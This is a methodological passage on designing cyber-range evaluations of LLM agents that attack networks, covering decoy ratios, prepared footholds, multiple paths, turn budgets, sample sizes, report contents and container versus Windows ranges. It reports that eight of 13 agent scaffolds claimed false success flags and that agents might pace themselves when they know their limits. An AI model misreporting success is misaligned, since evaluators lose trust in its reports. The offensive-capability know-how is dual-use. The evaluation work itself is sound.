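A test must keep the mix of distractors the same as the network grows. *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* (2026) simulates networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 hosts, using measurements from 30 real containers. The two smaller networks have one decoy each and the largest has ten, so the ratio drops from one decoy per ten hosts in the smallest network to one per hundred in the others. Each decoy advertises 780 open ports and can stall a scan for 300 seconds. Scanning ten of them one after another could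 take 50 minutes, most of a RangeBench run. Simulation makes it easier to reach 1,000 hosts, but this one covers only finding hosts and services, not the attack that follows.

### Starting from a prepared foothold

To tell a harder exploit apart from lost findings or a shortage of time, evaluators could save the state of the network and the agent when the agent captures the second host, then try the third hop in three ways:

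- The agent continues as normal with whatever budget remains.
- The agent continues with its own history but a full new budget.
- A fresh agent starts from the same foothold with a full budget and a short, accurate record of the hosts, access and passwords found so far.

Suppose the agent completes the third hop in 60%, 70% and 85% of these runs. The extra budget then accounts for 10 percentage points and the clean record for another 15. The failures in the remaining 15% of runs probably come from the difficulty of the hop itself. The record must contain everything the hop requires, or the fresh agent faces an impossible task, but it shouldn't show which password to use next.

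This comparison leaves out chains where the agent never captures the second host. The guided attacks used to validate RangeBench could provide footholds on those chains too, at least for the fresh-agent runs.

Prepared footholds also make long paths easier to study. On an eight-hop version of RangeBench, Kimi-K3 would attempt the last hop in only about 92 of 287 runs if its continuation rate stayed at 0.87. The margin of error for its success rate on that hop would be about 7 percentage points, compared with about 4 if all 287 runs started from the seventh host. Evaluators would still need some complete runs, because an agent that reaches the seventh host on its own may have worse notes than the prepared ones.

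AISI skips the initial break-in on its ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that attackers have many ways to get initial access, and that AISI wanted to know whether an agent could use that access to get further. A success rate from such a range isn't directly comparable with one that includes the initial break-in.

### More than one valid path

A test can separate the effects of extra distractors and extra routes with four kinds of network:

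| | One valid path | Four valid paths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hosts | Baseline | More routes, same number of hosts |
| 200 hosts | More hosts to search, same route | More of both |

Comparing the two networks with one path measures how much having more hosts to search reduces success, and comparing the two 50-host networks measures how much extra paths increase it. The 200-host network with four paths shows which effect is stronger when hosts and paths increase together. The four paths should start at different entry hosts, because otherwise one difficult entry host could block them all.

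*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes a scenario generator that lets its user set the number of subsystems, locks and objectives separately. A lock is a barrier that the attacker can pass only with a key, such as a login, found elsewhere in the network. But the average number of tasks in an attack rises with network size as well as with the number of locks and objectives. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would have to pick generated networks that require the same number of tasks. Twelve subsystems with 32 components give more than 11 million possible networks to choose from.

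Evaluators also have to check for routes they didn't intend. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) tests that permitted hosts can reach a protected service and that a sample of prohibited hosts can't. Such checks could catch some accidental shortcuts before an agent finds them. Recording the route of every successful attack would reveal others.

### Fixed and growing budgets

Testers can use a fixed budget to measure what an attacker can do in, say, one hour, and a budget that grows with the network to check whether success still falls when the agent has time to search. Kimi-K3 used about 1.7 extra tool calls for each added host, so a reasonable rule might be 300 turns for the smallest network and two more for every host added. A 500-host network would then get nearly 1,300 turns.

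One long run can provide both results if the evaluator records when the agent completes each hop. The success rate for a 300-turn budget is then the share of runs that finish within 300 turns. AISI similarly reports results for The Last Ones as the average number of steps completed against tokens spent. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, since it might otherwise pace itself differently. The long runs are worthwhile because agents solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with an increased budget.

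### How many chains and runs?

Testing every combination of four sizes, four information levels, two numbers of paths and three starting conditions would take 96 runs per chain, or about 27,600 with 287 chains. Evaluators can leave out most of these. Size and information need all 16 combinations because the effect of one may depend on the other. The extra paths and the two additional starting conditions need testing only in the smallest and largest networks, which adds six runs per chain. The total falls to about 6,300 runs for each model.

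The number of chains depends on the statistical method. Under the Hoeffding bound that Jiang and colleagues used, a margin of m for the difference between two network sizes requires

G = 2 ln(2/0.05) / m²

chains, or about 2,950 for a margin of 5 points. The number is much smaller if few chains change outcome between the two sizes. If a share f of them does and the success rate falls by d, the usual formula for matched pairs gives a margin of about 1.96 × √((f − d²)/G). The table assumes a fall of ten points.

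| Method | Margin with 287 chains | Chains needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | ±16.0 points | about 2,950 |
| Usual formula, different chains in each network | ±8.1 | about 750 |
| Matched pairs, 30% of chains change outcome | ±6.2 | about 450 |
| Matched pairs, 20% change outcome | ±5.0 | about 290 |

A pilot study could therefore save a great deal of work by measuring how many chains change outcome.

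Repeated runs reduce the part of the variation that comes from luck. This can be large. In one attempt on the same range, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a service with a ready-made tool, while in another it wrote its own exploit and captured the host, as Liu and colleagues observed. With r runs per chain at each size, the variance of the measured difference is

(B + W/r) / G,

where B is the real variation in the effect of size between chains and W is the luck in a single pair of runs. In the 30% example, B and W add up to 0.29. If B is 0.08 and W is 0.21, four runs per chain cut the number of chains needed for ±5 points from about 450 to about 200. But the number of runs at each size rises from 450 to about 800. Repeats therefore make most sense when ranges are expensive to build, and new chains when they are cheap. Repeats don't narrow the Hoeffding bound at all, because it depends only on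 the number of chains and the possible range of each result.

Adding chains narrows the margin of error less if they reuse the same vulnerabilities. Jiang and colleagues filled the 861 positions in their 287 chains with 213 different vulnerabilities, so each appears about four times. If 2,950 chains drew on the same 213, each would appear about 42 times. The chains would then be far from independent, and the true margin could be wider than 5 points.

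Jiang and colleagues used about 26 minutes of machine time to build each accepted range, including the time spent on rejected ones. At that rate, 2,950 chains at two network sizes would take about 2,560 hours to build and up to 5,900 hours to attack with each model. Running 100 ranges in parallel would reduce the total for one model to about three and a half days. Networks larger than 50 hosts would probably take longer to build.

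### What a report should state

| What to report | What it helps readers judge |
|---|---|
| Hosts visible at the start and by the end | How much of the network the agent had to consider |
| Share and type of distractors | Whether they were quick to dismiss or convincing decoys |
| Hops on the intended path, entry host included | Whether a longer path explains a lower score |
| Number of intended paths, and the routes agents took | Whether extra hosts opened shortcuts |
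| The agent's starting position and information | How much searching remained |
| Limits on turns, tokens and time | Whether larger networks got more budget |
| Last hop completed in each run, and why the run ended | Whether the agent got stuck, refused or gave up |
| Runs that reached a limit, for each network size | How far a larger budget might help |
| Chains, runs per chain and chains that changed outcome | How precise the size effect is |

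Liu and colleagues come close to this for AgentCyberRange. They list the hosts, decoys, chain hosts and subnets of every range, and their software records whether a run finished, timed out, used up its steps or hit a technical fault. Working out afterwards how a run ended takes a lot of work. For the survey by Peng and colleagues, more than 15 researchers spent four months reviewing over 1,500 logs by hand.

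A test can't rely only on an agent's own claim of success. In many tests, the agent proves it has completed a task by reporting a piece of text called a flag. Of 13 open-source scaffolds that Peng and colleagues tested, eight reported at least one false flag, and switching to a stronger model didn't eliminate the problem. In a comparison of network sizes, a false flag could end a run early, which could be mistaken for a failure to search a large network.

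### Containers, virtual machines and Windows

Ghanem criticised common container-based hacking challenges because a quick scan from any container revealed the whole network. They also ran almost entirely on Linux and lacked realistic monitoring and misleading clues. AISI instead chose to run virtual machines, which imitate complete computers, on its own powerful servers. Newer container ranges such as RangeBench have separate network segments, but RangeBench and AgentCyberRange still omit attacks on Windows domains and cloud accounts.

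Containers need far fewer computing resources than full machines. Acosta and colleagues ran networks of 5 to 27 nodes inside one virtual machine with 8 GB of memory, and building and checking each network took about one to twelve minutes. If a full Windows machine needed 4 GB, the same memory would hold only two, and a 500-host network would need about 2,000 GB. An evaluator could save memory by using full machines for the attack path and containers for the distractors. But an agent might notice the difference and skip the containers, so some distractors would have to be full machines too.

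Using virtual machines also involves compromises. Help Net Security reports that AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, on Zero Energy because it didn't work well with virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.

Generating networks automatically makes large samples practical, but it can leave out the clues that connect one part of a real network to another. Ghanem gives the example of a document in one segment that reveals how another segment works. Designers can plan such a clue by hand, but a generator that combines ready-made weaknesses may never produce one. Building by hand is slow, however, and Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

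Generated ranges may also contain fewer long attacks than their chain lengths suggest. The 226 networks that Acosta and colleagues generated have up to ten objectives, but only five have more than seven, and only 42 include steps that require access gained on another host. An objective can be as small as decoding a file, so ten objectives don't necessarily mean ten hops. All 226 networks passed the deployment checks, but the checks don't exploit every flaw in sequence. Similarly, Skandylas and Asplund's guarantee that their virtual-machine networks are solvable holds only if every flaw has a working exploit that doesn't crash anything.

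A sensible compromise would be to measure the effects of size and path length on generated container networks, then repeat the main comparisons on a few hand-built networks of full machines. If success fell by a similar proportion in both, the container results would be more credible.

The hand-built networks should include Windows machines. *AEGIS* (2026) describes an exercise network with 37 Windows machines, four Linux servers and five network appliances. Its Windows machines use central accounts. In such a network, one administrator's password can give access to many hosts at once, which a chain of unrelated Linux flaws can't reproduce.

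AISI acknowledges that a network without cloud services, like Zero Energy, is unusual today. A test that includes cloud accounts has to count the access an intruder gains as well as the hops, because a powerful cloud login may let the intruder copy data or change permissions without capturing any hosts.
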